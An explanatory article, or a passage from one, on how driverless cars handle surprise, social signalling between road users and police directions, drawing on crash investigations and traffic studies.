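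Cummings adds that deep learning finds patterns but cannot reason about causes, which a car must do to handle a new situation. This criticism has held up better, since even the best model tested by Chembu and colleagues got many questions about causes wrong. She also argues that combining neural networks with written rules would not solve the problem, because neither can handle much uncertainty.

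Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made a similar argument in a 2016 interview. He said that a person who has seen few parades can still reason that it is best to stop and wait for a large crowd, whereas a machine might fail to recognise the crowd because it doesn't match the machine's stored examples of individuals. Yet a rule to wait for crowds is easy to write once someone has thought of parades. When Marcus reprinted the interview in 2023, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem for the cars but insisted that unusual events had not.

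### The shuttle in Las Vegas

Cummings uses a minor collision between a driverless shuttle and a lorry as an example of a situation that needed the highest level of reasoning. By her account, the lorry was slowly backing up for more room, and its driver, who did not know the shuttle was driverless, expected it to back up too. The shuttle could not reverse and had no rule for the situation, so the lorry hit it. She argues that a human driver would have understood the need to negotiate.

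The investigators' account differs in several ways. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, the crash happened on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The lorry was reversing into an alley to make a delivery. Its driver had seen the shuttle on test runs and knew it was automated. He told investigators he had assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, and he did not mention expecting it to reverse.

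The shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. It began to slow at 30 metres, since its makers had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. When the gap was 3.1 metres and the shuttle had almost stopped, the attendant on board pressed an emergency button as a precaution. The lorry kept coming while its driver watched a pedestrian in the alley on his left. He waited for the pedestrian to get clear before he looked right again, and by then his front tyre was hitting the shuttle. The collision happened 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped, and nobody was hurt.

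Cummings's claim that the shuttle could not reverse needs qualifying. Either of its two identical ends could serve as the front, and the attendant could drive it with a hand-held controller. But in automated mode it could only follow its mapped path. The emergency button also switched off the motor and applied the brakes, so after the attendant pressed it, no software could have moved the shuttle.

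The people on board did have the intuition that Cummings describes. They saw what was about to happen, and they waved while the attendant struck the window with his palm. But they could not sound the horn, because it was on the controller, which was in a storage compartment. The company later told attendants to keep the controller within reach. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It named the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing factor.

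The lorry driver had delivered in that part of the city for at least 15 years, but his own expectation proved wrong. He was also reversing the wrong way into a one-way alley, and the police cited him for it.

The shuttle still did badly. A bus driver would probably have sounded the horn within two or three seconds. But that response is near the bottom of Cummings's ladder, because a programmer could write it as a rule, such as "if you have stopped and a vehicle keeps coming towards you, sound the horn". Deciding whether to reverse, and how far with traffic behind, would have taken more judgement. The crash supports her point that the shuttle's software had no plan for another driver's mistake, but it is weak evidence that a machine can't be given such a plan.

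### What Cummings holds now

Cummings's position has hardened since 2021. In the slides for her 2025 keynote, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she says generative AI should "never" be used in safety-critical systems. This would rule out the newer driving models that grew out of language models. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their end-to-end systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo has tried the same tools and doubts they are safe enough by themselves.

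Cummings wrote in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (February 2026) that pattern recognition "approximates reasoning" but "is not actual reasoning" and generalises poorly under uncertainty. If Simon was right, much human intuition is pattern recognition too, so pattern recognition alone can't be the whole difference between drivers and machines. The difference would have to lie in which patterns each has learned and what each can do when none of them fits.

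Cummings's main example is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her. The robotaxi then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it moved towards the kerb. Cummings writes that the software had predicted the first collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet the car sped up and didn't sound its horn. She says the car "forgot" the woman after the impact because computer vision "has no memory".

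The first part of this criticism is strong, because many drivers who saw someone stranded in the road ahead would have slowed down before they could say what might happen. The claim about memory is too general, because other software can keep the last position of an object that disappears. Cruise's software failed to use what it had just recorded. Engineers who examined the crash for Cruise found that the woman's legs remained visible to a side camera, but the software did not track them. It also wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after such a collision.

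Cummings also argues that generative models can't reason reliably about space or everyday physics. Most of the research she cites for this dates from 2020 to 2024, and some of it tested GPT-4 or older models, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. She says such models reach at best 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning, but cites a 2023 paper about systems that generate pictures from text, which is a different task from planning a path. Newer results don't show that she is wrong about driving, though, since in tests of models that write out their reasons, the reasons were only loosely connected to the path.

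### How people respond to surprise

Human intuition often fails in emergencies too. In a 2000 review of braking studies, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, 1.25 seconds when they see an ordinary signal such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds when something moves unexpectedly into their path. At 25 mph, a car travels about 8, 14 and 17 metres in those times.

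Expectation can also make drivers miss a hazard in plain view. Steven Most and Robert Astur had people in a driving simulator follow arrows of one colour, blue or yellow, until a motorcycle suddenly pulled into their path. Drivers hit it much more often when its colour did not match the arrows they were looking for.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the poor performance. A driver may meet an oncoming car in the wrong lane once in a lifetime, so they get no practice, and the feedback comes too late to help. A fleet encounters rare events more often. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, so an event that occurs once per million miles will probably never happen to them. Waymo's cars, with 271 million driverless miles by the end of June, would have encountered it about 270 times. The company can learn from those encounters if it notices them and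 works out what the car should have done.

Researchers have tried to express surprise as a number. One measure is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that an observer had given to whatever happened, so an event with a 1% chance scores 6.6 bits. This works badly when several outcomes are equally likely. If the car ahead could take any of four exits from a roundabout, each exit scores 2 bits, though none would startle anyone. Residual information corrects for this by comparing p with the probability of the likeliest outcome:

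r = log₂(p_max / p)

All four exits now score zero. If an oncoming car has a 99% chance of staying in its lane and a 1% chance of crossing the line, crossing still scores 6.6 bits.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver around this idea. It predicts several futures for the other vehicle and assumes at first that the vehicle will obey the rules. The model uses a version of residual information to calculate how badly the driver's current plan is turning out, and adds this up over time. The driver replans only when the total passes a threshold. Drivers are therefore slower to react to a danger that develops gradually. For example, if the threshold is 1 and surprise jumps to 2 units per second, the driver responds after half a second. If surprise instead starts at zero and grows by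 1 unit per second every second, the response takes 1.4 seconds.

The model also includes some human limits. Its driver considers a limited number of plans and needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The driver judges a car's approach by how fast the car's image grows, which is roughly Wv/d² for a car of width W at distance d, closing at speed v. People can't perceive very slow growth. With an illustrative threshold of 0.003 radians per second, a driver closing at 5 metres per second on a car 1.8 metres wide would not notice the approach until about 55 metres away.

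Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human responses to a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing the line. They then kept the same settings for a situation they had not used for tuning, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely matched the timing, choice and execution of drivers' manoeuvres in experiments. The study covered only three situations, and the researchers selected by hand which traffic norms applied in each.

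Waymo (2026) calls its version ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it to judge whether its cars avoid collisions as well as a careful, competent person would. ReD doesn't drive the cars. An older model called NIEON predicts when a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger would react. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested NIEON and the company's driving software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and the software 75%, a difference of one crash in eight in a small sample. Waymo has an obvious interest in such benchmarks, and four of the seven people who wrote the ReD paper work there, though the company has released the research code for non-commercial use.

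If a few equations can reproduce how people respond to a sudden threat, a machine could have at least this part of intuition. But ReD does not apply to Brooks's closed street in Cambridge, where the driver had minutes to decide and no legal way out.

### Seeing more and reacting sooner

A driverless car may not need a human's intuition if it has better senses and faster reactions. Radar measures the speed of an approaching car directly, so a machine doesn't have to wait, as a human driver does, until the car's image grows fast enough to notice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a mix of sensor types as indispensable and cameras alone as not enough. Tesla's designers would dispute that.

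A hypothetical example illustrates the benefit of quick reactions. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to begin braking and the machine takes 0.3 seconds. Both cars then brake at 7 metres per second squared.

| | Pedestrian appears 20 m ahead | Pedestrian appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Driver at 25 mph | Hits at 20 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| Driver who had slowed to 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits at 15 mph |
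| Machine at 25 mph | Stops in time | Hits at 13 mph |
| Machine that had slowed to 15 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

At 20 metres, a machine's fast reactions make up for its lack of foresight, but at 10 metres it avoids the pedestrian only if it has also slowed down in advance. Fast reactions and anticipation can partly replace each other, but a car that has both is much safer.

Quick reactions help only if the software recognises the danger. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg in plenty of time to stop but still hit her. Cummings points out that lidar can't measure the depth of water and has blind spots for long, thin objects, and that Waymo's cars have run into poles and gates.

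Fast braking can also surprise the driver behind. In her analysis of California crashes from 2023, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind in half of the cases, compared with about 30% of crashes between human drivers. She attributes these collisions to "possible false detections", meaning that the car braked for something that wasn't there. In some of them, the car may have braked for a good reason that the driver behind had not yet seen.

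### Which of the abilities machines have

Machines can fill in some of what is hidden. Maps supply signs and kerbs that the sensors can't see, and networks trained on video predict the covered part of an image well. Inferring danger from what is hidden is harder. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) simulated a driver passing an object that blocks the view. The simulated driver showed humanlike caution, produced by a single calculation that weighed progress against the value of finding out more. This shows that software can infer hidden danger in one simple scene, but the study modelled human behaviour and did not test a driverless car.

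Software can easily remember an object that has gone out of sight, since a program can store the object's last position and speed for as long as its designers like. Networks can also learn that objects persist when hidden. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed a video-prediction network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, in which an object might vanish behind a screen. The network's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on one standard test. On a harder test released the same year, the models covered did little better than chance, while people got nearly everything right. Machines can therefore remember hidden objects, but a particular car may not use that ability. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost track of the woman under the car.

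Machines are weakest at recognising the purpose of other road users' actions. They predict routine intentions, such as a turn or a lane change, well enough to drive in cities every day, but they have failed when the purpose was unusual or depended on somebody else's mistake. The shuttle had no response to a lorry driver who wasn't looking, and Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cummings attributes a third of the California crashes to unexpected actions by others. That share doesn't measure how often the cars read people correctly, and human drivers misread each other too.

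The evidence on whether driverless cars notice odd situations is mixed. The Waymo car in Austin that asked remote staff about a school bus in January 2026 had correctly flagged its uncertainty, but a person gave it the wrong answer. In Phoenix, the towed pickup persistently failed to go where Waymo's software predicted, and two cars hit it. A running total of surprise, like the one in the model by Schumann and colleagues, might have exposed that mismatch before the collisions. The same calculation could make a car slow down before it had identified the cause. No developer appears to have published how often its cars notice such things, or how they compare with drivers who watch the same scenes.

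## How road users communicate, and how much of it a machine reads

People on the road keep giving signs of what they mean to do. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sorts these signs into two kinds. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects a person's own movement but that others can also read as a cue. For example, a driver who slows well before a crossing also suggests that the car will stop. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a nod, a flash of the headlights or a toot of the horn, passes on information without changing the sender's movement.

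Implicit cues are often ambiguous. A driver who slows may be giving way, looking for a house number or reading a text message. But implicit cues are harder to fake than explicit signals such as a wave, which a driver can give and then drive on anyway, because a car that has lost most of its speed has already done most of what giving way requires.

A signal of either kind only starts the exchange. Each person then responds to the other until one of them has gone. Adjusting to each other like this is a separate skill from recognising signals. A car could correctly identify every wave and every touch of the brakes and still cause confusion if it reacted a second too late.

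### Two drivers at a narrow gap

Suppose parked cars narrow a two-way street to one lane for 30 metres, and no sign gives either direction priority. Anna approaches from one end and Ben from the other.

| Move | What the other driver can take from it | Could a programmer state it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who is nearer, keeps her speed | She means to go first | Yes, as a default that the nearer car goes first |
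| Ben slows | He may be giving way | Partly, since he may be looking for somewhere to park |
| Anna sees a van behind Ben and slows too | She may have changed her mind | Partly, since the rule can mention vans but Ben can't see her reason |
| Ben creeps forward | He thinks she has offered him the gap | Partly, since creeping can also mean impatience |
| Anna speeds up slightly | She still wants to go first | No, since how much and how soon depends on what Ben has just done |
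| Ben pulls in to the kerb and stops | He is giving way | Yes, unless he is parking |
| Ben flashes his headlights | Go ahead | Partly, since a flash can also be a warning |
| Anna drives through and raises a hand | Thanks | Yes, and nothing depends on it |

A programmer could list most of the signals. The possible sequences of signals are far too many to list, but the software doesn't need such a list, because it can respond to the situation at each moment. When two cars meet at a narrow gap, a rule such as "go if the other car has pulled in and stood still for a second, and stop if it moves" would probably work in most cases.

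Each driver's move changes what the other will do, which is the harder part. A planner's cost sum leaves this effect out if it weights possible futures by fixed probabilities. At the gap, the probability pₖ of each future depends on the trajectory τ the car chooses, so pₖ becomes pₖ(τ).

A driverless car's software might assign a penalty of 5 to waiting and 20 to meeting Ben in the gap. If it assumes a fixed 50% chance that Ben will come, the average penalty for going is 10, so the car waits. Ben may reason the same way, and then nobody moves. But if Ben would come only 5% of the time once he saw the car moving firmly, the average penalty for going is 1, and the car should go. Two drivers who both reasoned this way would meet in the gap, so people also rely on small differences, such as who arrived first.

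Timing can cause trouble even where the rule is clear. At an American four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first. Barry Brown, who has filmed self-driving systems in the United States, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that the cars stop and take a very long time to decide. He says they sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, so they stop again.

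A simple calculation suggests why small cues matter. If two drivers each start at a random moment within the same two seconds, and each needs half a second to notice that the other has started, both will set off about 44% of the time. If they notice the first slight roll of the wheels within 0.2 seconds, this falls to 19%. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan adds that a car can't take a "time-out" from the exchange by stopping, because the people around it will interpret the stop as part of the exchange.

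### Counting gestures in Leeds, Athens and Munich

If much of this communication took place through hand gestures and eye contact, a driverless car would be at a serious disadvantage. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports observations from six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where pedestrians cross without traffic lights, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. At each site, one observer watched a pedestrian while another watched the approaching driver. In 701 of the 989 crossings they recorded, a pedestrian and a vehicle were heading for the same space at about the same time.

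No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their headlights. Drivers made a hand gesture in 19 (4%) of the 475 interactions for which observers recorded this, and pedestrians did so in 38 of 700 (about 5%). But 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

The researchers also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people had relied much more on the vehicle's speed, distance and other behaviour than on the driver, and about half said they had used no information from the driver. Only 27% reported using eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

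This is good evidence against the idea that drivers and pedestrians usually settle who goes first by waving. It is weaker evidence about eye contact, which the observers had planned to record but dropped after a pilot study because they couldn't reliably tell when it happened. The only figures on it come from people's own accounts. The team also avoided rush hour, and they expect more open signalling on slower roads and in deadlocks. Anna and Ben's gap is such a deadlock, as was the closed street in Cambridge where Brooks needed somebody to point.

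Rare gestures also add up across a fleet. If each robotaxi had 100 encounters like these a day and pedestrians gestured in 5% of them, a fleet of 4,000 cars would meet 20,000 gestures daily. Most probably wouldn't matter, since the person's movement would show the same thing, but in some cases the gesture is the only clue.

### The family at the kerb

One such case appears in *The Halting Problem*, a study in which Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed in detail how encounters unfolded in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of these cars approaching a family of four at the side of a residential street.

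A family wanted to cross a road where there was no crossing. A self-driving car slowed, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When they began to walk, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement. Somebody in the back seat wound down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

The car evidently failed to act on the wave, but that alone would have been harmless. Many human drivers insist on giving way after being waved on, and the pedestrians simply cross. The danger arose because the car stopped for 11 seconds, which any pedestrian would take as an offer to let them cross, and then moved off just as the family started to do so. It could have avoided this without reading any gestures, by staying still once people who had been waiting beside it stepped into the road.

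Brown and his colleagues found this kind of confusion over yielding to be the main problem in their recordings. The videos can show how an encounter goes wrong but not how common the problem is, because enthusiasts filmed them and chose what to upload. The cars were also running software from 2023 or earlier.

In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) lists five elements of movement that drivers combine to make offers, accept them and show urgency: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. He also objects that the software classes everyone with a human shape as a "pedestrian", whether the person is marching in a demonstration or running after a bus. Networks that predict movement from raw images may be less limited than his description suggests, but a car that could not distinguish the marcher from the runner would mispredict how both will move.

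Groups pose a similar problem. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. The robots avoided hitting people but did not recognise who was walking with whom. When a robot stopped suddenly, people nearby sometimes stopped too, unsure whether to go or wait. The robots moved slowly across an open floor, so the findings don't transfer directly to cars, but groups matter on the road as well. If a father has crossed and his small daughter is still on the kerb, a good driver will expect her to follow.

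### Pedestrians who saw an empty driving seat

In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher, Wendy Ju and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people need to see a driver by disguising the driver as a car seat, so that the car seemed to be driving itself. They studied 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a small roundabout. People reported seeing no driver, yet they interacted with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

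This fits the evidence from Leeds, Athens and Munich, and the exception resembles the family's experience. People coped well when they couldn't see a driver, but badly when the car seemed about to do one thing and then did another. The car still had a human driver, who slowed and stopped with a human sense of timing, so the experiment tested the loss of a visible driver but not the loss of the driver's skill.

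Some road users do miss eye contact with drivers. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects public comments on driverless cars, including one from a cyclist who waits for eye contact at junctions to settle who goes next, and who can't do this with a driverless car "as THERE ARE NO EYES". People who comment may well be more worried than the average resident. But cyclists have good reason to want to know they have been seen, since they share the road with cars for whole journeys and a driver who hasn't noticed them can kill them. Eye contact gives them some evidence that the driver has noticed, whereas a slowing car may be slowing for something else.

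### Lights, words and horns

Designers have tried to supply the missing reassurance with displays on the outside of the car, such as light strips, symbols or words. In 2018 Koen de Clercq and colleagues had 28 people stand at the edge of a virtual road and hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Displays on cars that were giving way made people feel safe for more of the time, and the word "WALK" was the least ambiguous design. But telling a pedestrian to walk is risky, because a second car may be coming in the next lane. A display that shows only what the car will do avoids that problem.

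Abstract lights have the opposite weakness, because people have to guess what they mean. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people rated the same signal, a pulsing light with a fast sound, best for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who mistook the second message for the first could step out in front of a car that was about to set off. Other tests, including one by Michael Clamann, Miles Aubert and Missy Cummings in 2017, found no improvement in understanding. Lee and colleagues cite that study, among others, as suggesting that people go by the vehicle's speed and movement instead.

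Most research on displays has taken place away from real traffic. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorted work published since 2014 by theme and counted 62 entries on visual displays and 44 on sound, but only 10 on real deployment or road tests. It counted 11 on people with different physical, sensory or cognitive abilities. A blind pedestrian can't see a light strip and listens for the car instead, but electric cars are quiet at low speed.

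Companies have nevertheless given driverless cars some ways to signal. A Waymo product manager told Tech Brew (2023) that the company planned to let people nearby know what the car was "thinking about". Waymo has since shown symbols on the car's roof dome, for example to tell drivers behind that the car is waiting for a pedestrian. Its cars can also sound the horn, although Brown claimed in 2024 that driverless cars could not. That summer, Waymo's cars kept San Francisco residents awake by honking at one another in a parking lot at four in the morning. Engineers had programmed them to honk at any vehicle that reversed too close, which is sensible on a street but not in a lot where dozens of cars are moving in and out of spaces.

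### How a car can brake so that people understand it

If people rely mainly on movement, a driverless car may need little ability to read gestures. But its own movement then matters more, because pedestrians have no other cue to what it will do. A planner that chooses the most efficient safe trajectory for the car may choose one that pedestrians find hard to interpret.

If a car travelling at 25 mph is 40 metres from a crossing where a man is waiting, it could brake in several ways to let him cross.

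| How the car brakes | When slowing begins | When the car stops | Distance left to the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently, at 1.6 m/s², straight away | At once | After 7.2 s | None |
| Late, at 4 m/s² | After 2.2 s | After 5.0 s | None |
| Firmly, at 3 m/s², straight away | At once | After 3.7 s | 19 m |

With late braking, the man sees no sign for more than two seconds that the car will stop, and he may reasonably conclude that it won't. Gentle braking gives him a sign sooner, but it is slight at first. If he doesn't cross until the car has stopped, he also waits longer than he would with late braking. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models* cites studies in which pedestrians found yielding cars harder to understand when they approached slowly. Firm early braking is clearest, though passengers may dislike it, and a car that stops 19 metres short may puzzle the driver behind.

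The best choice depends partly on whether pedestrians wait for a car to stop fully before they cross, and the studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues have conflicting results on this. In the team's own data, drivers were more likely to slow for a pedestrian than to stop. Lee and colleagues conclude that driverless cars needn't always stop completely either. That seems right for traffic flow, but a car that keeps rolling has to make it obvious that it has detected the pedestrian.

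### The pedestrian's upper hand

People can take advantage of a car that communicates clearly and always gives way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but a collision is worse for both than giving way.

Suppose that waiting costs a pedestrian w seconds, that being hit is as bad as losing C seconds, and that the car fails to give way with probability q. On average, crossing costs qC, so it pays to cross when

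q < w / C

If waiting takes 5 seconds (w) and being hit is as bad as losing 5 million seconds (C), about two months, the pedestrian should cross only if the chance of the car failing to stop is below one in a million. Perhaps one human driver in a thousand is looking at a phone, so the pedestrian waits, even at a crossing where the law gives them priority. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in ten million encounters, the pedestrian can walk out in front of it. The car can't deter them, because everybody knows it will brake.

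Pedestrians have this advantage only if the car can detect them in time and has enough distance to brake, as Millard-Ball explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. According to UC Santa Cruz, he thinks the advantage could encourage neighbourhoods designed around people on foot. He also thinks slow progress through cities could make driverless cars less attractive to own or ride in.

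*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested the game with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. It hit nobody, but a human safety operator had to make three emergency stops. In the model that best matched people's choices, a crash was as bad as losing 3 seconds. People care far more than that about being run over, so the participants most likely didn't believe the vehicle would hit them.

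The participants in the three emergency stops said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This supports Millard-Ball's reasoning, because people push harder when they are sure that something will stop the car. But these participants were relying on a human ready to brake, which a robotaxi does not have, and the result does not show whether the public will come to trust the software as much.

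*Wait or cross?*, a 2026 study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and thought it less dangerous. But during Tech Brew's five Waymo rides in San Francisco in June 2023, pedestrians and drivers gave the car a wide berth. That may well change as people see the cars stop and learn to expect it.

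Drivers can exploit a cautious car as easily as pedestrians can. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that robotaxis were too timid. One said that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" while other cars cut in front of it, so it was constantly braking hard. Riders may not see the hazard that made a car hold back, but their accounts match what the game predicts.

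### Why a cautious robot freezes

A cautious machine can also get stuck when nobody is taking advantage of it. Trautman and Krause (2010) found in *Unfreezing the robot* that once a robot moving through a crowd faced complex enough surroundings, existing planning software classified every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stood still or made needless manoeuvres.

Suppose two people stand on opposite sides of a street 7 metres wide. Each could walk in any direction at 1.4 metres per second, so after 1.8 seconds each could be anywhere within about 2.5 metres of where they started. That leaves a strip less than 2 metres wide that neither could have reached, which is too narrow for a car. A planner that avoids every place where a person might be will find no way through, even though the two people are only chatting across the road.

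Better predictions help, because people on a kerb usually stay there. But they don't solve the problem in a dense crowd, where people will occupy all the space if nobody makes room. Human walkers get through because others lean or step aside as they approach. To account for this cooperation, Trautman and Krause predicted the robot's path and everyone else's together, which is the same change as letting pₖ depend on τ at the narrow gap. In later trials in a crowded university cafeteria, a robot that modelled cooperation did about as well as one under human remote control, while one without this model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

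The freezing problem is milder for cars, since lanes and signals keep people out of one another's way most of the time, but it still occurs at busy crossings and outside stadiums. Designing a car to rely on people making room solves the problem but introduces a new risk. The car must correctly detect whether people have seen it, because a pedestrian looking at her phone at the kerb won't step back.

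### Robotaxis become more assertive

SFist (2025) reports that Waymo's cars have begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, as most human drivers do, although the rules technically forbid it. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took journalists on a ride to observe the change.

In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off with the car beside it to avoid waiting its turn. In a sense this is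 skilled communication, because drivers in the cross-traffic can easily read a car that goes when its neighbour goes.

Residents disagreed about the results. One frequent passenger now takes Waymos into the busy city centre, which she used to avoid because they weren't agile enough. A man on his way to the gym was less pleased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front bumper. "I was taken off guard," he said. A human driver might have done the same, but he expected a Waymo to wait. People had come to predict the cars' behaviour partly from their reputation for politeness, so a change in the software made the cars less predictable for a while.

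These reports are based on one ride, some anecdotes and the company's explanation, so they show that the cars' behaviour changed but not whether encounters with pedestrians became safer or smoother. It would be useful to compare how often people step back, hesitate or start running in front of the cars before and after an update. Waymo's cameras presumably record these reactions.

### Local habits

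Assertiveness that suits San Francisco may be wrong elsewhere. At the intersections that Lee and colleagues observed, 84% of pedestrians in Athens kept up their pace as they crossed, compared with 41% in Leeds and 21% in Munich. Only 3% in Munich crossed without stopping, compared with nearly 40% in the other two cities. The sites differed in layout and in who used them (most of the Leeds pedestrians were young adults near a university), so the gap isn't purely cultural. But a car trained in Munich to predict that pedestrians will stop at the kerb would sometimes be wrong in Athens.

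Explicit signals vary as well. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, yet British drivers often do it to mean "go ahead". In some other countries the usual meaning is closer to "I'm coming through". A program can store a different meaning for each place if someone finds out what local drivers mean by a flash, not just the official meaning.

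A machine also cannot work out such conventions simply by practising. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested software that had learned to drive in simulation among copies of itself, with no reward for giving way at stop lines or to pedestrians. In 63 scenarios, one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them, although the other vehicle should have, and the stop line affected the outcome in only one scenario. The software stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and gave way to 85% of those already moving.

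The software had learned a good deal about adjusting to others, since it mostly gave way to people who were moving. It had not learned the shared understanding that a line on the road, or a person standing at a crosswalk, determines who goes first. Copies of one program can coordinate on almost any convention, but people in a given city already have their own. Software can learn that local convention only from recordings of people there, from written rules or from a reward for following it.

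## Directions from police and road crews

Drivers must by law obey a police officer's signal even when it contradicts a green light, so missing one is more serious than missing another driver's wave, which usually wastes only a few seconds. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that most European countries have joined, puts an officer's instructions above traffic lights, signs, road markings and the ordinary rules. The United States hasn't joined it, but American states have similar laws.

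Manual traffic control is the engineering term for a person, usually an officer, directing traffic in place of signals and signs. Road crews also direct traffic with cones and flags, and a patrol car can do so by weaving slowly across the lanes. These directions are hard to program for because they can override part of the car's map without warning. A cone that a worker put down ten minutes ago may close a lane that the map shows as open.

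The override is easy to write. *DriveCombo*, the test of traffic-law reasoning, already ranks orders from people at the scene above traffic lights. It is much harder to tell whether someone has given an order, what it means and whether it still applies. The signs are often improvised, so the same closure might be marked by cones, tape or a patrol car parked at an angle. Obeying can also create a new problem. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the police send it on a detour to a freeway it isn't allowed to use.

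### Six things the car must do

Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction where the light is green but an officer is standing in the middle. To obey her, the car has to do six things in order:

1. Notice her among the other people in the scene, even though the green light seems to settle the matter.
2. Recognise her authority. Uniforms vary, builders wear the same bright jackets, and a passer-by who steps in after a crash may be worth following although he has no legal power.
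3. Read the order. A raised palm means stop, but a circling forearm could mean "go" or "hurry up".
4. See whom she is addressing, which may be the driver in the next lane.
5. Remember the order after her arm comes down or a bus passes between them.
6. Know when it ends, perhaps because she signals again, or because she walks back to her patrol car and leaves the traffic lights in charge.

A mistake at any step can stop the car from following the order. If a car got each step right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would still go wrong at about 6% of such junctions.

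Under the Vienna Convention, drivers must interpret an officer's gestures. An outstretched arm is an order to stop for everyone whose path would cross the direction of the arm, so each driver has to work out whether it applies to them. The officer may then lower her arm while the order remains in force, so software that uses only her current posture would miss it.

Cones have authority only because a road crew put them there, but other people can move them. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck at an on-ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo said one car had pulled over behind cones because its only other route was the freeway, where the company's cars then needed a human driver. Other Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closure. A witness wrote on Reddit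 that a couple of people then moved cones and a construction sign to let traffic through. Any car that arrived later would have found a gap that looked as if the road crew had left it.

### The officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The software correctly interpreted an officer's signal and stopped the car before the line. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without being waved on and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong take these details from Waymo's filing with NHTSA.

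The car had detected the officer, identified him as someone to obey and interpreted his directions correctly. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not adequately keep following an order while the person who gave it was out of sight.

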